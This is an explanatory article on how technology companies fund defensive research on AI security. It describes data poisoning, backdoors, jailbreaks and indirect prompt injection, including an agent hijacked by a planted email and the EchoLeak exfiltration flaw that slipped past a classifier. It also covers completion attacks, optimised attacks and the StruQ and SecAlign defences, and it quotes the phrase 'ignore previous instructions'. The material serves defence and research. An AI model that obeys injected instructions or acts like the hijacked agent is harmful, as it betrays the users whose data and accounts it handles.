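# How technology companies fund defensive research on AI and language-model security

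## What is being defended, and what counts as funding

Technology companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay for some of the research on protecting computer systems from attack. They give grants to universities, reward outsiders who report flaws, run competitions, contribute to shared funds, offer free access to their models and assign their own engineers to the work. Some of this work protects AI systems themselves, especially those built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from vast collections of text to predict how a given text continues. The rest of the work uses language models to look for flaws in other people's software and propose repairs.

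An announcement about "AI security" can refer to either activity, and its headline figure can represent money, free use of a product, or both. To compare such figures, readers need to know something about what attackers can do to an AI system and what a company gives up when it promises support.

### An email assistant and its weak points

Suppose a company builds an assistant on a language model and connects it to employees' email. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages or a reply to a customer. For each request, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the emails that seem relevant into one long text. The model continues that text, and the software turns the output into an action, such as sending a message. Attackers can interfere at several points in this process. *Adversarial Machine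 Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies most of the possible attacks.

An attacker's earliest chance to tamper with a model is through its training data. Developers gather text from an enormous number of websites, and some datasets are little more than lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy a domain on such a list and replace its content. This is called data poisoning. It can plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker chose when it later encounters a particular word or phrase, for instance in an email. The attacker may need to control only a small part of the dataset. A company that builds on somebody else's model takes on a related risk, because a backdoor in the original can survive the company's further training.

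The next thing to defend is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies them has the model itself and can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Even an attacker who can only send queries may learn something about the weights from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered one layer of commercial language models this way. What attackers learn about the weights also helps them design further attacks.

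Attacking the assistant through its inputs is easier, since anyone who can write to it can try. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who might ask the model to play a character without scruples, or put the request into a code that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. Prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who hides instructions in material that the model will read. A stranger could send the employee an email containing an instruction, in invisible text, for the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that a user types in directly.

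OpenAI staged a prompt injection attack on its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which has an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). An automated attacker planted an email containing hidden commands among a user's messages. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but after reading the planted email it wrote to the chief executive to resign on the user's behalf, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. This was a demonstration, but products in commercial use have had similar flaws. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, analyses one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. A single crafted email could extract data without a click from the recipient, and it got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch such messages. Microsoft fixed the flaw,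 and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can only summarise, the employee gets a misleading summary. If it can search files, send messages and approve payments, the attacker can try to use all of those functions.

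Finally, the assistant is also ordinary software. It has a login page, a database and dozens of components from other suppliers, any of which may contain a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use). Someone who breaks in through the login page can read the employee's mail without manipulating the model.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Software engineers have largely beaten SQL injection, an older attack that looks much like prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same defence does not work against prompt injection. Many websites store information in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's input into a command, the visitor can type another command into a name field and the database will run it. Programmers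 now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database treats the input only as a value.

A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around the email, train the model to give the system prompt priority, or add a detector for suspicious passages. These measures make attacks fail more often, but the model can still obey the email. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats markers and role labels as useful engineering but not as a hard boundary. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore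 previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Some researchers think the difficulty is fundamental. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same form and do not enforce a separation between them. The proof rests on three claims: a shared representation prevents the model from reliably working out where text came from, untrusted text takes part in the same computation that steers the model's output, and finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways of wording the same instruction. Even if the proof holds, it would not cover a model with separate channels for instructions and data.

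Nobody yet knows how to build a model that is guaranteed to separate instructions from data, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open research problem. Such a model might not be enough, because the paper also notes that hostile data can do harm even when the model follows no instruction from it. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to pay a supplier's bill. If the assistant takes the account number from a forged invoice sent by email, the money goes to a fraudster, even though the assistant did what the employee asked.

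According to *SoK* (2026), a preprint that maps the known attacks, researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection can be contained in practice but not solved. Even OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to be more hopeful, wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

Containment mostly means limiting what a deceived model can do. David C passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's files, because the company would not give the stranger that access. This makes the assistant less convenient, since people want an email assistant so that it can read strangers' messages and act on them. A grant for defences against prompt injection can therefore pay for lower odds of a successful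 attack and for smaller losses, and the results need fresh testing whenever attackers or models change.

### Two kinds of security work, and AI safety

All the protections for the email assistant belong to the *security of AI systems*, which means defending models, their data and the products built on them against attack. *AI for cyber defence* means using AI models to find and repair weaknesses in other software and networks. For example, a model might read a hospital's source code and propose a patch, which benefits the hospital even if it uses no other AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, covers both activities. NIST's summary of the draft lists them as separate focus areas, alongside a third on resisting attackers who use AI.

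Research on securing AI systems can look like research that uses AI for security, because both use the same tools. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to build the automated attacker that searches for prompt injections in Atlas. The attacker is an AI model, but the work counts as security of AI systems because it protects an AI product. Most similar cases can be classified the same way, by what the work protects.

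Some projects fit neither heading well. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a cybersecurity request for proposals, mainly sought studies of how well AI models can carry out attacks and how much they help human attackers. Defenders need these measurements to decide what to prepare for, although the measurements don't fix any weaknesses by themselves. Such studies are closest to NIST's area of AI-enabled attacks.

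AI safety research is harder to divide from security, partly because people use the words loosely. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose to separate them by intent. Safety means that an AI system avoids causing *unintended* harm, and security means that it withstands *intentional* attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. But an attacker can easily alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A defence against accidents can thus be useless against an attacker, which is a good reason to count safety and security funding separately.

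Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that safety and security depend on each other. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car breaches its security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. They point out that not everyone separates the two as they do, since the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under "safety". The name of a funding programme is therefore weak evidence of what it funds. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on safeguards that survive deliberate tampering by an attacker. It also invites work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the intended task and no attacker is involved. One topic covers both safety and security, because the company wants safeguards that resist hostile retraining as well as ordinary retraining that accidentally weakens them. Only a list of the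 funded projects could show how such a programme divides between safety and security.

### The forms of support

Companies support this work in six main ways. Each leaves a different gap in the public record.

| Form | How it works | What a published figure may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | A company pays a researcher or institution for a proposed project | How much of the sum the company has paid |
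| API credits | A recipient gets prepaid use of the company's models, usually valued at list price | How much the recipient uses, and what that use costs the company |
| Bug bounty | A company makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws | The total paid, if the company publishes only its top reward |
| Prize | An organiser pays the best entrants in a competition with set rules and a deadline | Whether the organiser awards the whole pot |
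| Pooled fund | Several donors pay into one fund, which chooses the projects | Each donor's share |
| Staff time | Employees do the work themselves or help outsiders with it | The number of hours and the salary cost |

An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which other programs use a company's model. API credits suit research that consists largely of running that model. Unlike cash, they cannot pay a doctoral student or buy time on a competitor's system. Programmes often mix the two. OpenAI, for example, offers its cybersecurity grants in units of $10,000 "in the form of API credits, direct funding and/or equivalents", so the number of grants does not show how much cash was paid.

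The forms of funding also differ in who bears the risk of failure. A grant pays for work before anyone knows the result, while a bounty or prize pays only for success, so an outsider who searches for a month and finds nothing is not paid for that month. The company benefits from all the searching but pays for only a fraction of it. Bounties work well for flaws that a skilled person can find in days, but badly for research into a new model design, which may take years and fail.

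Pooled funds give donors less control over which projects are chosen. The AI Safety Fund describes itself as independent of its funders and accepts applicants who have criticised them. A company that awards its own grants can make the same promise, but it still chooses the recipients. When a company contributes staff time, it keeps full control of the work, which tends to follow its own products and priorities.

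### Promised, paid and used

A commitment is the amount a funder has promised, while a disbursement is the amount it has paid out or, for credits, the amount recipients have used. The two can differ widely, especially when the commitment is worded as "up to" an amount, which sets a maximum but no minimum. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access for cyber defenders, also mentions an earlier offer to US states and water utilities after attacks on water systems. That offer included "up to $1 million in no-cost API credits", along with model access and technical help. Recipients could have used the full $1 million or very little, and it is unclear from the wording whether the maximum applied to each recipient or to all of them together.

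A funding plan may allow for a wide range of totals even if it doesn't say "up to". In its 2024 call, the AI Safety Fund aimed to make eight to ten grants of $350,000 to $600,000 each, which could total anywhere from $2.8 million to $6 million.

A cash grant costs the giver the full amount even if the recipient never spends it, but credits that go unused do not cost the company their full value. Suppose a company promises up to $1 million in credits and approves applications worth $600,000, and recipients use $400,000 worth before the credits expire. The company could accurately publish any of these figures, but only the $400,000 corresponds to work done with the models.

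That $400,000 is still a list price, and the list price of a model has to cover more than the cost of answering one more request. It also contributes to research, training, sales staff and profit, most of which the company would pay for whether or not it gave any credits away. The extra cost of the gift is mainly electricity and time on chips. As a rough formula:

*cost to the giver = list value promised × share used × cost of serving one dollar's worth of use at list price*

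If each dollar of use cost the company 30 cents to serve (an invented figure, like the others in this example), the $1 million promise would cost it $1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.3, or $120,000.

The formula underestimates the cost of a gift that replaces sales. When a company's chips are fully busy, free users displace paying ones, and the cost approaches the lost sales. The same is true if the recipient would otherwise have bought the service. The giver may also gain in ways the formula leaves out, such as when recipients become customers after their credits run out.

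The credits may be worth more than their list price to a security team with a large backlog of code to check, and almost nothing to a utility with nobody free to act on the findings. For these reasons, credits and cash should be totaled separately, even when both are reported honestly.

### Four test cases

A university grant for defences against prompt injection is the clearest case of funding for the security of AI systems, because an attacker is targeting an AI product. The right figure for a cash grant is the sum paid, and any part given as credits belongs in a separate column. The grant counts even if the defence later fails, since the question is what the company funded.

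OpenAI describes giving a water utility free use of its models, which let teams review code and system configurations, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked. This support counts as AI for cyber defence, but it should not be included in a total for language-model security because it does not make language models harder to attack. It is also not research in the usual sense unless somebody studies the results and publishes a method that others can use. It should be measured by the amount of credit the utility used for security work, with a note that the figure is at list price.

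A bounty for a flaw in a chatbot's ordinary web login counts as funding for AI security, because AI systems include the products built on models, and a stolen login can expose a user's conversations and connected accounts. The flaw might be of a type that predates language models by decades, and a bank would pay for the same report. Vassilev and colleagues observe that AI, being software, inherits many weaknesses of the traditional software supply chain, and they reserve the term *adversarial machine learning* for attacks on the statistical, data-based properties of a model. By that distinction, the login bounty is security spending on an AI product, but it is not evidence that the company funds research on weaknesses specific to language models. Where a company publishes one total for all its bounties, outsiders cannot separate the two kinds of spending.

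Whether a grant to study how many AI agents interact counts as security funding depends on the project. An agent is a model that carries out tasks through tools with little supervision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) gives coordination errors as an example of a hazard without an adversary. A study of purchasing agents that accidentally drive up each other's prices is therefore safety research and does not count, while a study of how one hijacked agent passes malicious instructions to the rest counts as security of AI systems. A call for proposals that mentions only "multi-agent risk" does not show which kind of research it will fund, so it is more cautious to leave the grant out of the security total until the funder names a project that involves an attacker.

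## Research grants from companies and shared funds

### OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 with a fund of $1 million, offered in $10,000 units of cash or credits. It excluded projects that develop ways to attack systems and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results. It also published sixteen project ideas, such as sorting incident reports, finding flaws in source code and setting decoys for intruders. The list did not include prompt injection, and nearly all the ideas used AI to defend other systems. The clearest exception was confidential computing on graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, which protects data while the chip works on it.

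OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) lists eight recipients, starting with a university group that works on prompt injection. The table lists those eight alongside the four firms in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

| Year | Recipient | Work | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | David Wagner's lab, University of California, Berkeley | Defences against prompt injection | AI systems |
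| 2024 | Adam Breuer's lab, Dartmouth | Defences against attacks that reconstruct private training data | AI systems |
| 2024 | Mithril Security | Running language models in sealed-off hardware, so that even administrators cannot see users' data | AI systems |
| 2024 | Boston University | Improving models' ability to find and fix flaws in code | Other software |
| 2024 | University of California, Santa Cruz | Agents that respond to intruders on a network | Other networks |
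| 2024 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Automating decisions in red-teaming | Other networks |
| 2024 | Coguard | Finding mistakes in how software is configured | Other software |
| 2024 | Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training and free tools for investigators, journalists and students | Their investigations and security work |
| 2026 | Socket; Semgrep | Security of the components that go into software | Other software |
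| 2026 | Calif; Trail of Bits | Pairing AI models with experts who look for vulnerabilities | Other software |

Five of the eight recipients from 2024 were university groups, and three worked on protecting AI systems. OpenAI picked the eight as highlights, so they may not be typical. By March 2025 the company had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, a success rate below 3%, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence, the company's long-term goal). OpenAI did not name the other twenty projects or give the size of any grant in either announcement. If it had divided the original $1 million evenly among the 28 projects, each would have received about $36,000, some of it possibly in credits.

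The ban on offensive work left room for judgement. Red-teaming consists of authorised attacks, and software that plans them could also plan criminal ones. OpenAI still funded the MIT group, so it seems to have judged projects by their purpose rather than their techniques.

In March 2025 OpenAI invited proposals in five priority areas. Two were about securing AI systems: keeping models from leaking private training data, and making agents harder to attack. The other three were about using AI for cyber defence: patching software, detecting skilled and persistent intruders, and connecting AI to existing security tools. OpenAI also introduced microgrants of API credits for trying out ideas quickly.

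The program changed more sharply on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would now "focus on large-scale deployment of our models to accelerate cyber defense", according to *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a page on the grant-listing site Grantable. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits, ten times the original fund. The first four recipients were security firms. OpenAI asked for more teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which a doctoral student with a new idea for a model's architecture would struggle to show.

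OpenAI favoured practical work from the start, telling applicants in 2023 that it strongly preferred tools, methods and processes for defenders. The early program also paid for experiments that might fail, but the 2026 credits mostly pay for running OpenAI's models on other people's code. The program is now closer to the subsidised access OpenAI offers under Daybreak than to a research grant.

According to Grantable's summary of its 2024 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit made 22 grants worth $7.61 million in total, ranging from $50,000 to $1 million. Four of the five examples Grantable gives are university grants for "Superalignment", OpenAI's name for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people: $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, $524,000 to Stanford and $518,000 to Harvard. These are safety grants, and the Berkeley one is not support for Wagner's work on prompt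 injection. The fifth example is $1 million for the AI Safety Fund.

The cybersecurity grants may not be in that return. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) list OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the operating company, as the recipient of legal notices. If that company also paid the grants, the nonprofit had no reason to report them.

### Berkeley's defences against prompt injection

Wagner's group worked on the weakness behind prompt injection, which is that language models have no separate channel for data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a flaw in early payphones. The telephone exchange responded to a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice, so a caller with a toy whistle of that pitch could make free calls. Engineers eventually fixed this by giving control signals their own channel. The Berkeley researchers wanted a similar separation for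 language models, but training a new model from scratch would have cost millions of dollars, so they looked for a way to adapt existing ones.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", has two parts. The first is the front-end, ordinary software that takes the developer's instruction and the outside data separately and puts a marker before each. These markers are reserved tokens, so the front-end deletes any that appear in the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because an attacker could hide one marker inside another, so that deleting the inner one would complete the outer one.

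The filter targets what the researchers call a completion attack. The attacker's email contains a fake answer to the developer's request, followed by what looks like the start of a new request. The model then continues as if it had finished the first job. When attackers copied the real markers, the attack worked in 96% of test cases against an undefended version of Llama, one of Meta's open models.

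Markers are of little use until a model has learned what they mean, so the second part of StruQ is training. In ordinary instruction tuning, developers show a model many examples of an instruction, some data and a good answer. The model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input. Chen and colleagues altered the examples as follows:

1. They left half of the examples unchanged, to keep the model useful.
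2. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data, but kept the original answer as the target.
3. In the remaining quarter, they put fake markers and a fake answer before the added instruction, and again kept the original answer as the target.

(Examples with no data stayed as they were, because there was nowhere to inject anything.)

If one example asks for a summary of an email, and the altered email ends with "Name three rivers in France," the target is still the summary. The added instruction comes from the same collection as the legitimate ones, so the model cannot recognize it by its wording and has to learn to use the instruction's position.

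In mathematical terms, training minimises

*loss = −log p(good answer | input)*

where the input includes the injected instruction and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the good answer. The loss falls as the summary becomes more probable.

The researchers tested Llama and Mistral models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 208 test cases. Most of the tests injected an order to print "Hacked!". After StruQ training, none of the handwritten attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time. The models also stayed useful, as measured by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred their answers to a reference model's. That rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

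StruQ did worse against attacks that a computer had optimised. In Tree-of-Attacks with Pruning, a second language model writes an injection and revises it based on the target's responses, over about a hundred queries. StruQ cut this attack's success from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a string of text would make the desired output more likely. The resulting string looks like gibberish. Against StruQ, GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. GCG needs about 256,000 queries per test case, and many real attackers have no access to the weights, but its success showed that the training had not removed the weakness.

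Sizhe Chen and Wagner then worked with four researchers at Meta on a successor, *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024). *SecAlign* argues that StruQ's training objective was incomplete because it rewarded the good answer without discouraging the bad one. This would hardly matter for a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, since making "cat" more likely makes "dog" less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *V* to the power *L* different answers that are *L* tokens long, so making the summary more likely does little to make the list of French rivers less likely.

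SecAlign shows the model both answers. The bad one needs no human author, because the list of rivers is already in the dataset as the correct answer to the instruction that the researchers borrowed. They then apply direct preference optimisation, a method that developers commonly use to train models towards answers that people prefer. Its loss can be written as

*loss = −log σ(β × (g − b))*

Here *g* is the change in the logarithm of the good answer's probability since training began, *b* is the same change for the bad answer, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly a given change affects the loss. At the start, *g* and *b* are both zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doesn't change the good answer's probability but lowers the bad answer's log probability by 50, then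 *g − b* is 50, σ gives about 0.993 and the loss drops to about 0.007.

The difference showed up in the probabilities. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the bad answer was about −140 after StruQ and as low as −300 after SecAlign. Chen and colleagues also compared the two defences on newer models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. These were the success rates of the strongest optimised attack they tried:

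| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Every handwritten attack in this test failed against SecAlign, and general usefulness on the main benchmark did not fall. The researchers had trained the model on injections at the end of the data. On a separate benchmark of about 9,100 cases, injections at the start succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 6.5% at the end. StruQ blocked more of these attacks than SecAlign, but its model often did not carry out the legitimate instruction either. On a test of general knowledge, SecAlign lowered the models' scores by two or three percentage points.

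The preference training for Llama-7B took about two hours on four high-end chips, so this research did not need a large company's computers. A modest grant of computing time could cover the training, though not the researchers' salaries.

SecAlign needs a clear boundary between instructions and data, which is hard to draw in an agent that gathers material from many places over a long conversation. Chen and colleagues expected that future attacks might get past it and recommended using it alongside detectors and limits on the surrounding system. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) supported that expectation, reporting that attacks designed around the models' architecture broke defences that rely on fine-tuning. The percentages above therefore show how the defences performed against the attacks of their time, and a buyer should not read them as the odds of an attack succeeding today.

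The acknowledgements in StruQ list nine sources of support, including OpenAI, Google, IBM, the US National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They do not give OpenAI's share or name the program that its money came from. OpenAI is not among SecAlign's sponsors, so it would be wrong to count both papers as products of its $1 million. SecAlign credits Meta-BAIR Commons, a partnership between Meta and Berkeley's AI research laboratory. For Berkeley's part, it also credits the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM.

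The benefits also extended beyond the sponsors. The Berkeley researchers released their code for both defences. A few months after the first version of StruQ, OpenAI researchers introduced the "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in outside data. OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a generalisation of StruQ but do not claim that OpenAI got the idea from them.

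### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a pooled fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body for the safety of the most capable models. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (later listed as his organisation Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn joined as philanthropic donors. Together, the companies and donors committed more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

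The Forum's announcements give only the total, but the tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit records $1 million given in 2024 to Meridian Prime, which administered the fund. OpenAI may have given more in other years. The companies also had a political reason to contribute, because earlier in 2023 they had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in AI systems. The Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

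Meridian, an organisation independent of the companies, ran the AI Safety Fund's first two grant rounds. For the first, in April 2024, it invited particular researchers to apply. They were to develop methods for testing the capabilities and risks of advanced models, and the fund would pay only for research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round was open to anyone eligible, and its cybersecurity call limited projects to one year. Reviewers were to consider a proposal's likely effect on safety, its feasibility, its team's record, and its plans for outside review and for handling dangerous findings. The fund also applied a conflict-of-interest policy to applicants.

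Proposals for the cybersecurity call were due on January 20, 2025. In June Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum announced the recipients on December 11, almost eleven months after the deadline. Some recipients may have started work before the announcement, since the Forum wrote that they "have received" their money. Still, a plan to study a particular model could have become outdated in that time.

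The second round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The average grant was at least $450,000, more than ten times what OpenAI's original fund could have paid each of its 28 projects. About one proposal in ten succeeded, a much higher rate than OpenAI's.

The round also covered biosecurity, synthetic content and the behaviour of agents, so only part of it concerned computer security. Three projects clearly did:

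- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.
- Nemesys Insights is building a benchmark and measuring how much AI helps people, apparently in attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is testing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.

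All three projects measure abilities and risks, as the fund's call had asked, and do not build defences. A fourth project, "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models" at the research organisation FAR.AI, may be closer to the security of AI systems, judging only by its title. The Frontier Model Forum did not publish the size of each grant, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the $5 million went to security. The Forum writes in *AI Safety Fund* that it plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

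### Newer calls and public partners

A larger call for research on how AI agents behave in large groups followed in June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million in funding, offered jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and supported by Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The partners asked for proposals on simulated environments for testing groups of agents, the ways such groups fail, the protocols that agents use to identify and trust one another, and methods of monitoring and control.

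Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. Researchers could ask for up to $300,000, or for $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years. The full $10 million would fund ten projects at $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000. Companies may take part but cannot lead a project. Applicants also had to explain why the market would not solve their problem without a grant, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. This condition is sensible for charitable money because companies already have reasons to pay for defences they can sell.

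Schmidt Sciences normally pays multi-year awards as a series of one-year gifts, and later payments depend on progress, so the amount paid may be less than the amount awarded. The work on identity and trust protocols is the most likely to deal with attackers, since using a false identity is an obvious way to get into a network of agents. The partners expected to choose recipients in autumn 2026, and the security total excludes the $10 million until they name projects.

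In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. The company suggests one experiment to test whether training can help defenders more than attackers. A researcher would fine-tune a model on skills such as detecting intrusions and securing systems, then measure how much it improved at both defence and attack. A larger improvement in defence would be encouraging, but the researcher would have to check that the attacking skills were really absent. Training can suppress a skill that an attacker later restores with a little more training.

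Companies also contribute to government-run grants. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among its public and private backers. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time and API credits. The institute does not say how much each company gave, or whether the companies gave cash or credits.

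Despite the UK AI Security Institute's name, the Alignment Project mainly funds safety research, on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. This research can help against attackers but usually has a different aim. The institute's Challenge Fund is closer to security, offering £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The institute's *Grants* page lists no company donors for this fund. Counting the Alignment Project's £27 million as company-funded security research would overstate the total, because much of the money is not from companies and most of the research is not on security.

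### Do sponsors steer the research?

A company that pays for security research has an interest in what the researchers study and what they find. It would rather learn about a flaw it can fix than read that its product is unsafe by design. Researchers need money and access to models, and may want another grant later, so they could soften their results or choose questions that the sponsor likes. The second is harder to detect, because every paper could be honest while important questions go unstudied.

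OpenAI's terms let it accept or reject any proposal at its sole discretion. It may also end the arrangement if it decides that a recipient's participation exposes the company or anyone else to a risk of liability or harm. A researcher who finds an embarrassing flaw might worry about how OpenAI would interpret that clause. OpenAI may use recipients' names and projects in its publicity, but recipients need written approval to use OpenAI's name for anything beyond stating that they won an award.

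Other terms protect the researcher. Recipients keep the intellectual property in their proposals, and the terms give OpenAI no right to review or block a publication. OpenAI asks applicants to explain how they will share their results. However, its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* requires them to accept that the company may develop or fund an identical project itself. Companies that receive thousands of ideas commonly take this precaution, but it leaves a rejected applicant with little recourse if OpenAI later builds something similar.

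StruQ, whose authors had money from OpenAI and Google, reported that the strongest attack still beat its defence more than half the time. This is some evidence against the idea that sponsors soften results, but the failure was in the researchers' own method, so reporting it did not harm the sponsors. SecAlign is a more delicate case because four of its six authors worked only for Meta. The paper mentions a later model with an improved version of the defence and calls it more robust than existing industry solutions. Meta has an interest in that claim, so independent tests would be more convincing than the authors' own.

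There is stronger evidence that sponsors influence which questions researchers study. Researchers cannot sell OpenAI's credits or exchange them for cash, so the credits favour research that uses OpenAI's models. Tinker credits similarly favour experiments in fine-tuning. When OpenAI shifted its program towards large-scale use of its models in 2026, university research on new defences became a poor fit. A company can reasonably pay for research it finds useful, but a field that depended on such grants would neglect work that no sponsor finds useful. To measure the effect, outsiders would need to compare the proposals OpenAI accepted with those it rejected, and OpenAI has published neither list in full.

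Pooled funds are the usual answer to this problem. If four competitors share the cost and an outside body picks the projects, no single company can easily steer the money towards its own product. But the AI Safety Fund's claim of independence from its donors became harder to believe in June 2025, when the donors' own industry body took over from Meridian. Even Meridian was not entirely separate from the donors. Its advisory committee included experts from AI companies, and the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) described plans to draw on the expertise of the Forum's members.

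Pooling also does not offset interests that the donors share. All four companies sell access to large models, and none would gain from a finding that such models should not handle email at all. Donors can shape the research before anyone applies by deciding what a fund is for. Three papers inspired the multi-agent call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all of which are partners in the call. The papers may well have identified the right problems, but a researcher who thinks they missed the main one starts at a disadvantage. Each funder can also attach its own conditions to the awards it pays for.

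The Alignment Project keeps company donors further from the decisions, since the UK AI Security Institute tells applicants the outcome and assigns a research sponsor to help those on the shortlist finish their proposals. But this arrangement has its own conflict of interest, because the institute also evaluates AI models, including those of OpenAI, which helps pay for the grants. In April 2026, OpenAI gave the institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, so it could test the model's abilities and safeguards. There is no sign that OpenAI's funding has affected a test, but publishing each donor's contribution would make it easier to judge the risk.

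## Bug bounties and research competitions

### From report to payment

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a set of rules and pays whoever first reports a flaw that meets them, so it doesn't have to choose between research proposals. It still influences what people study, because researchers tend to look for the kinds of flaws that earn rewards.

A researcher might suspect that an email assistant's login page lets one customer open another's mailbox. She first checks the bounty's scope, which lists the products and types of flaw the company will pay for. She then tests her idea on her own accounts, since OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid testers to go through other people's data, and writes a report with steps the company can repeat. OpenAI takes reports through Bugcrowd and Anthropic through HackerOne, two firms that run bounties for many clients. Reviewers repeat the steps, check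 whether anyone has already reported the flaw, and rate its severity, which determines the payment.

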